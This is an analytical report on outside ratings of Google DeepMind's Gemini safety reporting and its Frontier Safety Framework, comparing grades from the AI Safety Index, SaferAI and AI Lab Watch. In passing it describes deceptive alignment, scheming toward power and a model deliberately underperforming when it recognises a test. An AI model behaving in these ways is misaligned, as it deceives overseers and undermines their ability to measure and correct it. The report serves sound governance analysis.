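# Outside ratings of Google DeepMind's safety reporting on Gemini, 2024 to 2026

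## What does Google publish about Gemini's safety, and who grades it?

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, develops Gemini, a family of general-purpose AI models that answer questions, write code and carry out tasks on a computer. Google publishes documents about how it tests these models for safety. Since 2024, three outside assessors have graded Google and its competitors partly or wholly on such documents: the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI and the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman.

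A grade for safety reporting rates what a company discloses about its model, not how safe the model is. A company can write a full and candid report on a dangerous model, or almost nothing about a harmless one. Good reporting lets outsiders check the company's reasoning. It does not by itself make the model safer, though a company that expects critical readers may well test more carefully.

### Cards, reports and tests

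The basic document is the model card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe the model's uses, limits and test results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes its purpose as giving "essential information", including known limitations, safeguards and safety performance. Google's competitors OpenAI and Anthropic call their longer versions system cards. Google also writes technical reports, which it likened to academic papers in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). Its technical report on Gemini 2.5 puts the safety evaluations at the end, after architecture, training and performance.

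A safety framework is a company policy that covers all of the company's most advanced models. It sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what the company will do if a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and introduced the idea in 2023, counted twelve companies with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Google's is the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF). A framework report describes how Google tested a particular Gemini model against the thresholds in that policy. Google published one with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to explain, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), how it had tested the model and why it judged the model safe to release. Google also gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, early access and obtained assessments from outside evaluators, including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode.

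These reports centre on dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help with severe harm such as a biological or cyber attack. The results depend heavily on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and repeated attempts to bring out a model's full ability. A model that fails on its first attempt may succeed with a web browser and a hundred attempts. A low score can therefore result from a weak model or an inadequate test, and readers cannot tell which unless the developer describes the elicitation.

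Google has not published the same set of documents for every generation. The months in the table are those of first release, previews included.

| Gemini model | Release | Kind of safety document |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | February 2024 | Technical report |
| 2.0 | December 2024 | Model card |
| 2.5 | March 2025 | Model card, later a technical report |
| 3 | November 2025 | Model card and separate framework report |
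| 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Model card |
| 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Model card |
| 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Model card |
| 4 Argon | October 2026 | Safety & Security Report |

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than ninety pages and covers what a framework report would, and more. It has chapters on weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation, on how well the safeguards hold up under attack, and on loss of human control over the model. The weapons chapter includes a section on whether the model recognised that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. Argon is no longer Google's newest model. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced its successor's general release on 10 November in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*.

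### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind built its framework around thresholds that it calls Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). A CCL is a level of ability at which a model could pose severe risk unless the company adds safeguards. Google DeepMind lists four versions of the framework:

- Version 1.0, 17 May 2024: Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, presented the policy, with CCLs for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research.
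- Version 2.0, 4 February 2025: Google added CCLs for deceptive alignment, the case of a model that only pretends to share its operators' aims, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI governance documents.
- Version 3.0, 22 September 2025: Google added a CCL for harmful manipulation and, as Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, explained, extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that are very good at AI research.
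- Version 3.1, 17 April 2026: Google added a lower tier of thresholds, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe, and raised the recommended security for models that people could misuse.

The threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons shows how the procedure works under the current text, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026).

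Google DeepMind staff begin with threat modelling, in which they work out scenarios where someone uses a model to cause great harm and what the model would have to be able to do. For Gemini 3 Pro, they drew on public literature, case studies, expert surveys and the judgement of in-house experts. Google DeepMind conceded that its estimates of harm were "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data. The resulting threshold is called "CBRN uplift level 1". A model reaches it if it gives people with low to medium resources enough extra help in the scenarios to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google measures the extra help against a world without generative AI, and does not give a figure for "severe".

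Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, Google runs "early warning evaluations", which are dangerous capability tests based on those scenarios. It may skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. It also sets an alert threshold slightly below the CCL, so that a model close to the CCL does not reach it unnoticed before the next round of tests. Testers try to give the model suitable tools and computing time, since anyone who later builds on it will do the same. Google acknowledges that others may work much harder than its own testers to elicit the model's capabilities, and concludes that the tests should be conservative.

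Under its policy, Google repeats the full assessment for a later version of the same model only if that version is materially more capable and Google believes the added capability could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

When a model sets off the alert, Google studies how close the model is to the CCL, with internal and external experts "as needed", and draws up a response plan. The plan usually includes new safeguards. If Google decides that the model is still far from the CCL and that the risk remains acceptable, it may reset the alert threshold instead.

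If the model has reached the CCL itself, Google's staff develop safeguards against misuse: training the model to refuse, monitoring how people use it, acting against accounts, and patching jailbreaks (prompts that get round a refusal). They test these safeguards by attacking them, then assess the remaining risk and write a safety case, an argument others can examine that the severe risk has been reduced to an acceptable level. A governance body inside Google must accept the safety case before the model goes to outside users. For CBRN and other misuse risks, this requirement does not cover internal use or further development.

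A separate requirement covers the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who stole them could remove the safeguards. Google recommends "Security Level 2+", a level from a scale by the research organisation RAND with added protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Google can still decide that a different level is adequate.

The outcome of this procedure depends almost entirely on what Google considers "acceptable". Google weighs how well the safeguards work, how wide the release is and how often people have attempted such misuse. It also reasons that its own release adds little risk if another company's model is equally capable and has few safeguards. That is correct about added harm, but it also means that Google's standard can fall when the industry's does.

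In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI, an AI governance institute, called the update an improvement, mainly for its Tracked Capability Levels and stronger security. The reviewer was less satisfied with the governance section, which does not specify who makes which decisions, who can block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree. The reviewer also found no explanation of how "significant" CBRN harm differs from "severe" harm, although that word is the main difference between the two thresholds. Two months before the update, Google had partly answered the question of who decides by naming a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind as the body that approves model releases.

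Version 3.1 contains no promise to publish a model's test results. In the disclosure section, Google says it will "aim to share" information with governments if a model past a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and that it may consider telling other organisations. Any obligation to publish would have to come from Google's other promises or from the law.

### What Google promised and what the law requires

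In July 2023, Google and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases". The reports would include the safety evaluations the companies had run, including those for dangerous capabilities to the extent that publishing them was responsible. The commitments covered models more powerful than any then on the market.

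According to METR, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They also promised "public transparency" about how they carried out the commitments, except for sensitive commercial information. Fortune (2025) wrote that Google had committed to disclosing its models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, and to being open about its risk assessments and their outcomes.

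Neither set of commitments included a penalty, and neither specified how soon after a release the report had to appear. That left Google free to answer that a model card was "forthcoming" when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one in March 2025.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) eventually came out on 16 April. In it, the company promised a detailed technical report once per model family, and further reports on dangerous capability evaluations "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". When Google updated the card on 9 May, the opening paragraph still contained the promise of a technical report, but the sentence about regular reports on dangerous capabilities had been removed.

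Binding rules came later. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025. Companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Google has signed. METR quotes the Code as requiring signatories to define risk tiers that "are measurable", a standard that is hard for a threshold like "severe scale" to meet. The Code is weaker on openness to the public. Signatories send the full report on a model to the European Commission's AI Office, but they must publish at most a summary, and only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

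California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, goes further on publication. It requires a large developer to write a framework, comply with it and "clearly and conspicuously publish" it on its website. The developer must also publish a transparency report, with a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks, by the time it releases a new frontier model, a deadline that the voluntary commitments lacked. The law also affects how grades can be interpreted, because assessors in 2024 and for most of 2025 were judging what Google chose to disclose, while some of what it published in 2026 was legally required.

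### The assessors

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, launched its AI Safety Index in December 2024. For the index, a panel of experts gives AI companies letter grades for their safety practices, including reporting.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, uses percentages to score how well companies manage risk. It published its first ratings in October 2024, and since 2025 it has based each company's score only on its safety framework.

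Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in April 2024 as an unfunded one-person project to score AI companies on a weighted list of things they could do about extreme risks.

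## What grades did the AI Safety Index give Google, and why?

Google received a D+ in the first AI Safety Index, in December 2024, and a C in the fourth and latest, in July 2026. It ranked second of six companies in the first edition and has ranked third in every edition since, behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

### How the panel reaches a grade

The institute's staff begin by choosing indicators, such as whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy or pays outsiders who find flaws in its models. The latest edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), has 37 of them in six domains:

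- Risk Assessment: the tests a company ran on its flagship model, including tests by outsiders.
- Current Harms: the model's results on safety benchmarks, along with watermarking, privacy, safety incidents and military use.
- Safety Frameworks: the content of the company's safety framework.
- Existential Safety: plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
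- Governance and Accountability: the company's legal structure and its treatment of employees who report problems.
- Information Sharing: openness about how the company instructs its models to behave, participation in voluntary agreements, incident reporting and its stance on AI laws.

For each domain, staff compile a grading sheet of their findings on every company. Most of the information comes from public material such as model cards, research papers, testimony and news reports. For the second edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), staff described Google's account of its cyber tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro as highly detailed and its account of the biological and chemical tests as moderately detailed. Staff also survey each company about matters that companies seldom publish, such as outside testing and internal use of new models.

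A panel of academics and policy experts then reads the sheets. Each reviewer grades every company from A+ to F in the domains they know best, using an absolute standard instead of ranking the companies. The institute sets no fixed weights for the indicators, so two reviewers can reach different grades from the same evidence. One reviewer in July 2025 gave extra weight to governance because "the quality of risk understanding is kind of moot" if nobody has the power to act.

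The institute converts letter grades to points, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' points in each domain, then averages the six domains to get the overall score. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

| Edition | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | D+ (1.55) | D+ (1.32) | C (2.13) |
| July 2025 | C- (1.76) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.64) |
| December 2025 | C (2.08) | C+ (2.31) | C+ (2.67) |
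| July 2026 | C (2.01) | C (2.28) | C+ (2.66) |

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in its text. The table is probably right, since the institute's online scorecard also shows a C and the institute seems to round grades down. In December 2025 it gave Google a C+ for a Risk Assessment score of 2.68, although 2.68 is closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3). By the same rule, OpenAI's 2.28 is a C. OpenAI's grade therefore fell when its score dropped by 0.03 points, while Google's grade stayed the same after a drop of 0.07 points.

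Google's grades by domain moved more than its total did. The scores in brackets are the ones that the institute gave alongside the letters.

| Domain | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C (2.10) | C- (1.80) | C+ (2.68) | C+ |
| Current Harms | C+ (2.50) | C+ (2.50) | C (2.10) | C |
| Safety Frameworks | D- (0.80) | D+ (1.50) | C+ (2.45) | C |
| Existential Safety | D | D- (0.77) | D (1.15) | D |
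| Governance and Accountability | D+ | D (1.00) | C- (1.80) | C- |
| Information Sharing | D | B (3.00) | C (2.28) | B- |

### Why OpenAI overtook Google

Google led OpenAI in the first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), but was well ahead only on Current Harms, where it scored 2.50 against OpenAI's 1.68. Its models resisted jailbreaks best in the benchmarks the institute used, and reviewers regarded SynthID, Google's watermark for AI-generated content, as a leading practice. Google's lead had little to do with reporting, since the two companies tied on Risk Assessment and both came close to failing on Safety Frameworks.

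OpenAI declined to support the project that year, and Google responded to the survey only by pointing the institute's staff to material it had already published. The institute took one step off the transparency grade of any company that did not engage, but its method section does not make clear whether Google's reply counted as engagement.

Google's overall score rose by 0.21 points in July 2025, but OpenAI's rose by 0.78 and overtook it. The Future of Life Institute gave several reasons. OpenAI was the only company that had published its whistleblowing policy, which sets out how employees can report safety problems and how the company protects them. It published the policy only after journalists revealed its restrictive non-disparagement clauses. OpenAI also tested versions of its models without safeguards, which gives a better idea of what a model can do, and shared more about outside testing.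 It had a detailed specification of how its models should behave and, unlike Google, answered the survey.

OpenAI's biggest lead over Google was in Governance and Accountability, the domain that covers whistleblowing, where it scored 1.7 against Google's 1.0. Reviewers marked both companies down in this domain for lobbying against AI safety laws. They also criticised Google over past retaliation against employees who had raised concerns. The two companies tied at 3.0 in Information Sharing, the domain that includes the survey. OpenAI's survey answers may still have helped it in other domains, because staff added them to the sheets for those domains.

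Google stayed slightly ahead in Existential Safety. A reviewer called Google's safety documentation "well thought out, with a serious commitment to monitoring", but the panel found that it gave no solid basis for judging the risks acceptably low. OpenAI got an F after losing most of its researchers in this area.

Three of the institute's four recommendations to Google that summer were about disclosure. It asked Google to publish its whistleblowing policy, publish test results for models without safeguards, and be more open about outside testing while investing more in it. The fourth was to improve coordination between DeepMind's safety team and Google's policy team.

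### What lifted Google in December 2025

The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) raised Google's total to 2.08. Google gained 0.95 points in Safety Frameworks, 0.88 in Risk Assessment, 0.80 in Governance and 0.38 in Existential Safety.

This time Google had answered the survey. It still had no public whistleblowing policy, but it described its arrangements in enough detail to earn the highest assessment of any company for their quality. A reviewer also commended Google for extending its framework to harmful manipulation and to misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reviewer praised the early warning tests, though the panel had already credited Google's alert thresholds in July.

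Part of Google's gain probably came from more generous marking. Both 2025 editions assessed the same Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet its Risk Assessment score rose from 1.80 to 2.68. OpenAI's score in that domain rose by 0.80 and Anthropic's by 0.68. In July the panel commended Anthropic for running the only human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task. By December, Anthropic's latest round of testing included no such trial, but its score still rose. New survey answers from Google and Anthropic may explain some of these increases, but OpenAI's score also rose, and it had answered the survey both times. Google's improvement relative to its rivals was clearest in Safety Frameworks, where it gained 0.95 points and they gained about 0.5 each.

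Google's Information Sharing score fell from 3.00 to 2.28, although the institute commended Google in the same edition for becoming more transparent. The most likely explanation is a change in what the domain covered. The institute counted lobbying under Governance in July but moved it to Information Sharing in December, where reviewers criticised Google for opposing SB 53 and an earlier California bill, SB 1047. The move would also have helped Google's Governance score, so some of the rise in Governance and the fall in Information Sharing may reflect the reclassification rather than a change in Google's conduct.

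Google also lost 0.40 points in Current Harms. The institute had replaced two tests of resistance to attack with a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The institute also urged Google to do more to prevent psychological harm and to consider distancing itself from Character.AI, a chatbot company.

### Why the total stood still in 2026

Google's overall score barely changed between December 2025 and July 2026, but its Safety Frameworks grade fell from C+ to C and its Information Sharing grade rose from C to B-.

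The panel's main complaint about safety frameworks that summer was that companies had weakened their pause commitments, which are promises to stop development if a model comes too close to a danger threshold. One reviewer judged that Google had in effect voided the commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Reviewers found similar backsliding at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and objected that companies now allow themselves to relax their rules if competitors do not follow similar ones. Axios reported the retreat under the headline *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). In a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with the grades, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has sat on all four panels, accused companies of planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

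The pause commitments do not fully explain Google's lower grade. One reviewer singled out Anthropic's retreat for undermining frameworks across the industry, but Anthropic's grade in this domain rose from C+ to B-, while OpenAI's stayed at C+. The panel credited Anthropic with having a responsible officer and outside reviews of its risk reports. It criticised Google for "a lack of clear decision-making authority" and for having no internal or external audit mechanism. Google's Launch Review forum approves releases, but the panel found it unclear whether any internal body could stop one without the agreement of senior executives.

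The rise in Information Sharing is harder to explain. The panel's comments on the domain are mostly unfavourable to Google. Google publishes neither its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model) nor a specification of how its models should behave. Reviewers called the company "largely uncooperative on policy" and saw a gap between its political conduct and the public statements of Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. This was the first edition that could consider the framework report for Gemini 3 Pro, which came out after the winter edition's cutoff for evidence. But such a report belongs mainly under Risk Assessment, where Google's letter grade did not change.

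Google's scores in other domains must also have slipped a little, because its total fell even though Information Sharing gained at least 0.4 points, more than Safety Frameworks lost. If the institute rounded scores down to letter grades as before, the four domains with unchanged grades lost at least a third of a point combined.

The panel's advice to Google had also changed since the previous summer. In July 2026 it asked for clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit. It also wanted measurable thresholds, restored pause commitments, and lobbying in line with what Google's leaders say about safety. None of these recommendations was to publish more about Google's tests.

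### The overall grade as a measure of reporting

Half of the overall grade comes from domains that have little to do with safety reports. In 2026, reviewers considered lawsuits over deaths and self-harm that families linked to Character.AI's chatbots under Current Harms, and employees' dissent over Google's military contracts under Governance. Low scores in Existential Safety pull down every company's total. Max Tegmark, who heads the institute, told Fortune in December 2025 that reviewers found it "kind of jarring" that companies pursuing superintelligence had no plan for managing it safely.

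The institute does not publish a separate score for reporting, so the averages below combine the three domains closest to it as a rough substitute. The July 2026 edition gives no numerical scores for the domains. The averages are therefore this report's own calculations, made by converting the institute's rounded letter grades back into points.

| July 2026 | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
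| Risk Assessment | C+ (2.3) | C+ (2.3) | C+ (2.3) |
| Safety Frameworks | C (2.0) | C+ (2.3) | B- (2.7) |
| Information Sharing | B- (2.7) | B- (2.7) | B+ (3.3) |
| Average of the three | 2.33 | 2.43 | 2.77 |
| Official overall score | 2.01 | 2.28 | 2.66 |

Google's six letter grades average about 1.95, slightly below its official score because of rounding. Google does better on the three domains alone, and its gap with OpenAI shrinks from 0.27 to 0.10. That gap comes from a one-step grade difference in one domain, which is too small to rank the two companies on reporting.

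The same calculation for December 2025, when the institute gave exact scores, has the opposite result. Google averaged 2.47 on the three domains and OpenAI 2.85, a gap of 0.38, while their overall scores were only 0.23 apart. The overall grade is a poor measure of transparency, because in December 2025 it made Google look closer to OpenAI on reporting than it was, and in the other edition it made Google look further behind.

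Information Sharing is not a good substitute either, despite its name. None of its ten indicators directly measures whether a company published a safety report on time or how complete the report was, so Google's delay with the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card doesn't clearly fall under any of them. Two of the indicators concern the Future of Life Institute itself. One is whether the company answered the institute's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. The institute confirms that it issued the statement.

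The survey indicator is easier to defend than the one about the statement. The institute publishes the companies' answers, so a company that responds gives the public new information, as Google has done in the last two editions. Endorsing a ban is a political position, which a company could reject while still reporting fully on its models.

### How much weight the grades can bear

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and must assume that their official reports are true. It also finds it hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. Google's good marks for its tests therefore reflect how the panel judged the company's account of them, and don't show that anyone repeated the tests.

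Small score changes between editions mean little. The number of indicators went from 42 to 33, then 35, then 37, and the number of companies grew from six to nine. Only four reviewers have sat on all four panels: Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur. Two reviewers left and one joined between the last two editions. In December 2025, a domain score needed only three reviewers. When only three grade a domain, one reviewer lowering one grade by a full letter takes about 0.06 points off a company's total, nearly as much as Google lost between the last two editions. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see whether the panel agreed on Google.

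The institute accepts that its reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements. Revanur, for example, runs Encode, a group that advocates AI regulation, and the index grades companies partly on their stance on such regulation. These backgrounds matter most for grades that involve lobbying and much less for plain facts, such as whether Google has published its whistleblowing policy.

The grades are also falling out of date. The Future of Life Institute's staff stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, four months before Google published its long safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Both earlier winter editions appeared in December, but on 2 December 2026 the institute's home page still listed the summer edition.

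## Why did SaferAI and AI Lab Watch rank Google differently?

In July 2025, SaferAI ranked Google behind Meta, the AI Safety Index placed it third, and Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch (2025) placed it second of seven companies, ahead of OpenAI. Timing therefore explains little of the disagreement between SaferAI and AI Lab Watch. SaferAI scored only the promises in each company's safety framework, and Google makes few firm ones. Stein-Perlman scored what companies were doing about extreme risks and gave a large share of the points to safety research, where Google did well.

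### SaferAI's scores

In its first ratings, in October 2024, SaferAI placed Google second. It based that round on all of the companies' public documents, including system cards and research papers. By July 2025 it had switched to frameworks alone, and it gave Google 20%, behind Anthropic (35%), OpenAI (33%) and Meta (22%). The fall in Google's score doesn't show that the company had become worse at managing risk, because SaferAI had changed what it counted. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said that Google did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies.

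Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, defended the narrower scope. They argued that a framework commits a company to a continuing practice, while a model card or research paper may describe something the company did once. Counting every document could also favour large companies, which publish more. Model cards vary so much in detail, even within one company, that SaferAI found them hard to score consistently.

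The change hurt Google's rating because Google puts a lot of relevant information in documents outside its framework. Under SaferAI's rules, Google gets no credit for its framework report on Gemini 3 Pro, or for naming its Launch Review forum in a progress report instead of in the framework.

In the March 2026 version of their paper, the SaferAI researchers scored twelve companies on 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four dimensions that each make up a quarter of the total:

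- Risk identification: how the company finds risks, including unfamiliar ones, and works out how they could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk the company will accept, and which measurable thresholds follow from that.
- Risk treatment: the safeguards, the evidence that they work, and continued monitoring.
- Risk governance: who makes decisions, who checks them, and what the company tells outsiders.

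Each criterion has a checklist and is weighted by importance. A company scores 0% on a criterion if its framework does not mention the subject, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, 50% for a moderate one with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. The scale also has steps at 10%, 75% and 90%.

A company that writes "we may consider" a measure scores lower than one that writes "we will". Stelling and colleagues reasoned that a framework should settle what a company will do before a danger arises, so that its staff, regulators and the public can examine the plan. Vague wording also makes broken promises hard to identify. This matters more now that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, because a company can hardly violate its framework by not doing something it only said it might do. The researchers accepted that flexibility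 may be practical when the technology is so uncertain. On some criteria, they gave credit for outside audits, which can hold a company to account even without firm public commitments.

By this standard every company did badly. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score any company received on each criterion would have reached 54%. Google scored 20% and came fifth of twelve. The last column of the table shows how much each dimension contributed to how far Google scored below OpenAI.

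| Dimension | Google | Meta | OpenAI | Google's deficit to OpenAI, in points of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 22% | 23% | 32% | 2.50 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 27% | 28% | 1.75 |
| Risk treatment | 27% | 20% | 38% | 2.75 |
| Risk governance | 12% | 15% | 35% | 5.75 |
| Overall | 20% | 21% | 33% | 12.75 |

Google's four scores average 20.5%, but SaferAI published a total of 20%, presumably because it calculated the total before rounding the scores. Governance accounts for nearly 6 points of the 13-point gap between Google and OpenAI. With OpenAI's governance score and no other change, Google would have scored about 26% and come third.

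The governance criteria include auditing, board oversight and whether a senior executive is responsible for risk. Anthropic described such a role in detail, and three other companies mentioned a related one, but Google did not.

Google also lost points for its wording in the other dimensions. It linked its Critical Capability Levels to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase, and scored 10% on the criterion for stating how much risk it would tolerate. xAI scored 50% on that criterion because it had set a limit for misuse of more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. Google called its thresholds for misaligned models "exploratory and intended for illustration only", and therefore attached no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Google scored 25% or less on commitments to halt development when safeguards fall short, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI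 each scored 50%.

SaferAI rated Google among the best companies on some measures. Google was the only company to cover all four risk areas that SaferAI looked for: weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and AI research carried out by AI. It earned 75% for using RAND's scale to state the security each threshold requires. It also earned the highest score of any company for explaining why its safeguards fit its thresholds, but this was only 50% because no company showed that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk within its stated limits.

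Google ranks behind Meta by only about three quarters of a percentage point. Stelling and colleagues attributed the gap to Meta's more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release, and to Google's reliance on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". A criterion of average weight counts for roughly 1.5% of the total, so Google would match Meta if its score rose from 25% to 50% on two such criteria. The researchers said that the line between those two scores is not always sharp. To keep the scoring consistent, two of them reviewed every score that a colleague had first assigned. They also published their reasons for each score, so a reader who disagrees can find the relevant passage.

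G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, ranked ahead of Google in March with a score of 24%. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. People who know the scoring criteria can help a company meet them, even if they score every company by the same rules. SaferAI's help to G42 affects Google's rank, but not Google's score or the gap between that score and OpenAI's.

SaferAI gave Google the same total score in March 2026 as in July 2025, although Google had revised its framework in between. The March score must reflect at least part of that revision, because SaferAI credited Google for covering harmful manipulation, which Google added in September 2025. The AI Safety Index panel had raised Google's Safety Frameworks grade from D+ to C+ after the same revision. SaferAI's researchers gave more weight to how firmly Google committed itself, which the new subject matter did little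 to change.

The March scores came before version 3.1 of Google's framework, which addresses one of SaferAI's complaints. Google had scored 25% for its thresholds partly because it mostly used a single level for each danger, and it has since added the Tracked Capability Levels. Google lost the most points on governance, and the reviewer at GovAI still found the new version unclear on that topic. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

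SaferAI's ratings are a limited guide to Google's reporting because the researchers assess each framework as written. They don't check whether the company keeps its promises or whether its thresholds are sensible. They gave the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card despite having committed to share test results. Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro likewise could not affect Google's score. The researchers defended this approach by arguing that companies ought to put these practices in writing, and that a low score means the framework as written probably describes inadequate risk management.

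### AI Lab Watch's scores

In the April 2024 launch post, *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman said the site was in beta and asked readers for feedback. In May 2025, Stein-Perlman announced a replacement in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025) and said its content was written from scratch.

The new scorecard has seven categories. Stein-Perlman weighted each one by its importance for safety at the time and by how much could be learned about it from the available evidence. In the version of 13 July 2025, Anthropic scored 27%, Google DeepMind 21% and OpenAI 17%. The other four companies scored 5% or less.

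| Category | Weight | Google | OpenAI | Effect on Google's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 29% | 32% | −0.81 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 8% | 2% | +1.26 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 56% | 37% | +2.66 |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 4% | 5% | −0.12 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 5% | 0% | +0.60 |
| Risk information sharing | 8% | 13% | 32% | −1.52 |
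| Planning | 6% | 26% | 0% | +1.56 |
| Total | 100% | 21% | 17% | +3.63 |

The last column is the difference between the two companies' scores multiplied by the category's weight. In safety research, for example, Google was 19 percentage points ahead and the weight is 14%, which gives 2.66. That category covers publishing research on extreme risks for others to use and helping outside researchers, for example through mentoring and deeper access to models.

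Google's next largest gains came from planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon, and from preparing for scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while undermining their safety measures to gain power. Google scored only 8% on scheming, but this was the highest score of the seven.

Risk information sharing, the category closest to safety reporting, hurt Google's rating the most. It covers what a company tells others about incidents, risks and capabilities. Google scored 13%, less than half the score of OpenAI, Anthropic (35%) or even xAI (28%). Stein-Perlman ranked Google higher overall than the other two assessors did, but scored it well below its main rivals on disclosure.

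Google stayed ahead of OpenAI because information sharing counted for so little. OpenAI would have caught up only if that category had made up about 23% of the total, nearly three times its actual weight, with the other weights reduced in proportion. Risk assessment scores also depended on reporting, because Stein-Perlman had to judge the companies' tests from public information. If only those two categories had counted, at their original weights, Anthropic would have scored 42%, OpenAI 32% and Google 25%.

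In the announcement, Stein-Perlman wrote "I don't feel great about the numbers" and described the scorecard as mostly a collection of information. AI Lab Watch's front page carried a similar warning that the scores on particular criteria and the weights were "largely judgment calls".

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked in the comments why the site displayed so many numbers if its author had doubts about them. Stein-Perlman answered that they conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than any existing substitute. Someone who had helped design the site added that the numbers helped readers see where companies differed most, which would be hard to find in a lot of text. Another commenter asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant, and nobody replied. SaferAI at least defines the steps on its scale in words, though its scores depend on judgement too.

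In September 2025, Stein-Perlman announced that AI Lab Watch was no longer being maintained. Google's total had by then fallen to 20%, the figure that SaferAI's researchers cite. The Future of Life Institute dates the last update to 15 September, a week before version 3.0 of Google's framework and two months before Gemini 3 Pro and its framework report. The 13% for information sharing therefore covers Google's disclosure only up to the Gemini 2.5 generation and can't be used to judge whether the later reports were better.

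### Different subjects under similar names

SaferAI and AI Lab Watch also treated governance differently. It was Google's weakest dimension in SaferAI's rating, but AI Lab Watch did not score it separately. Google lost almost 6 points to OpenAI on governance in SaferAI's total, and gained almost 3 points on AI Lab Watch for technical safety research, which SaferAI leaves out. The AI Safety Index panel considers both, but governance is a whole domain, while technical safety research is one of four indicators in another domain. Google's third place in the index is consistent with that combination.

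The assessors often measured different things in categories that sound alike. SaferAI gave Google 75% on security for stating in its framework how well it should protect models at each threshold. Stein-Perlman gave Google 5% in a category on whether a company was preparing to protect its models from the most capable state-backed attackers by the time AI greatly speeds up research. Both scores can be right, since a company can specify a level of security long before building it.

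Stelling and colleagues noticed that Google and Meta swapped places between SaferAI's ratings and the other two. They think the assessments complement each other because they measure different aspects of safety practice. That seems correct for Google. Stein-Perlman could be right that its research and planning were better than OpenAI's, and SaferAI could also be right that its written commitments were weaker.

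### Evidence that the assessors share

The three ratings are not independent. In the Safety Frameworks domain of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on evidence from SaferAI's staff. In the Existential Safety domain, it uses AI Lab Watch's list of published safety research and adds newer work and companies that Stein-Perlman did not cover. It also names both projects as inspirations for the index.

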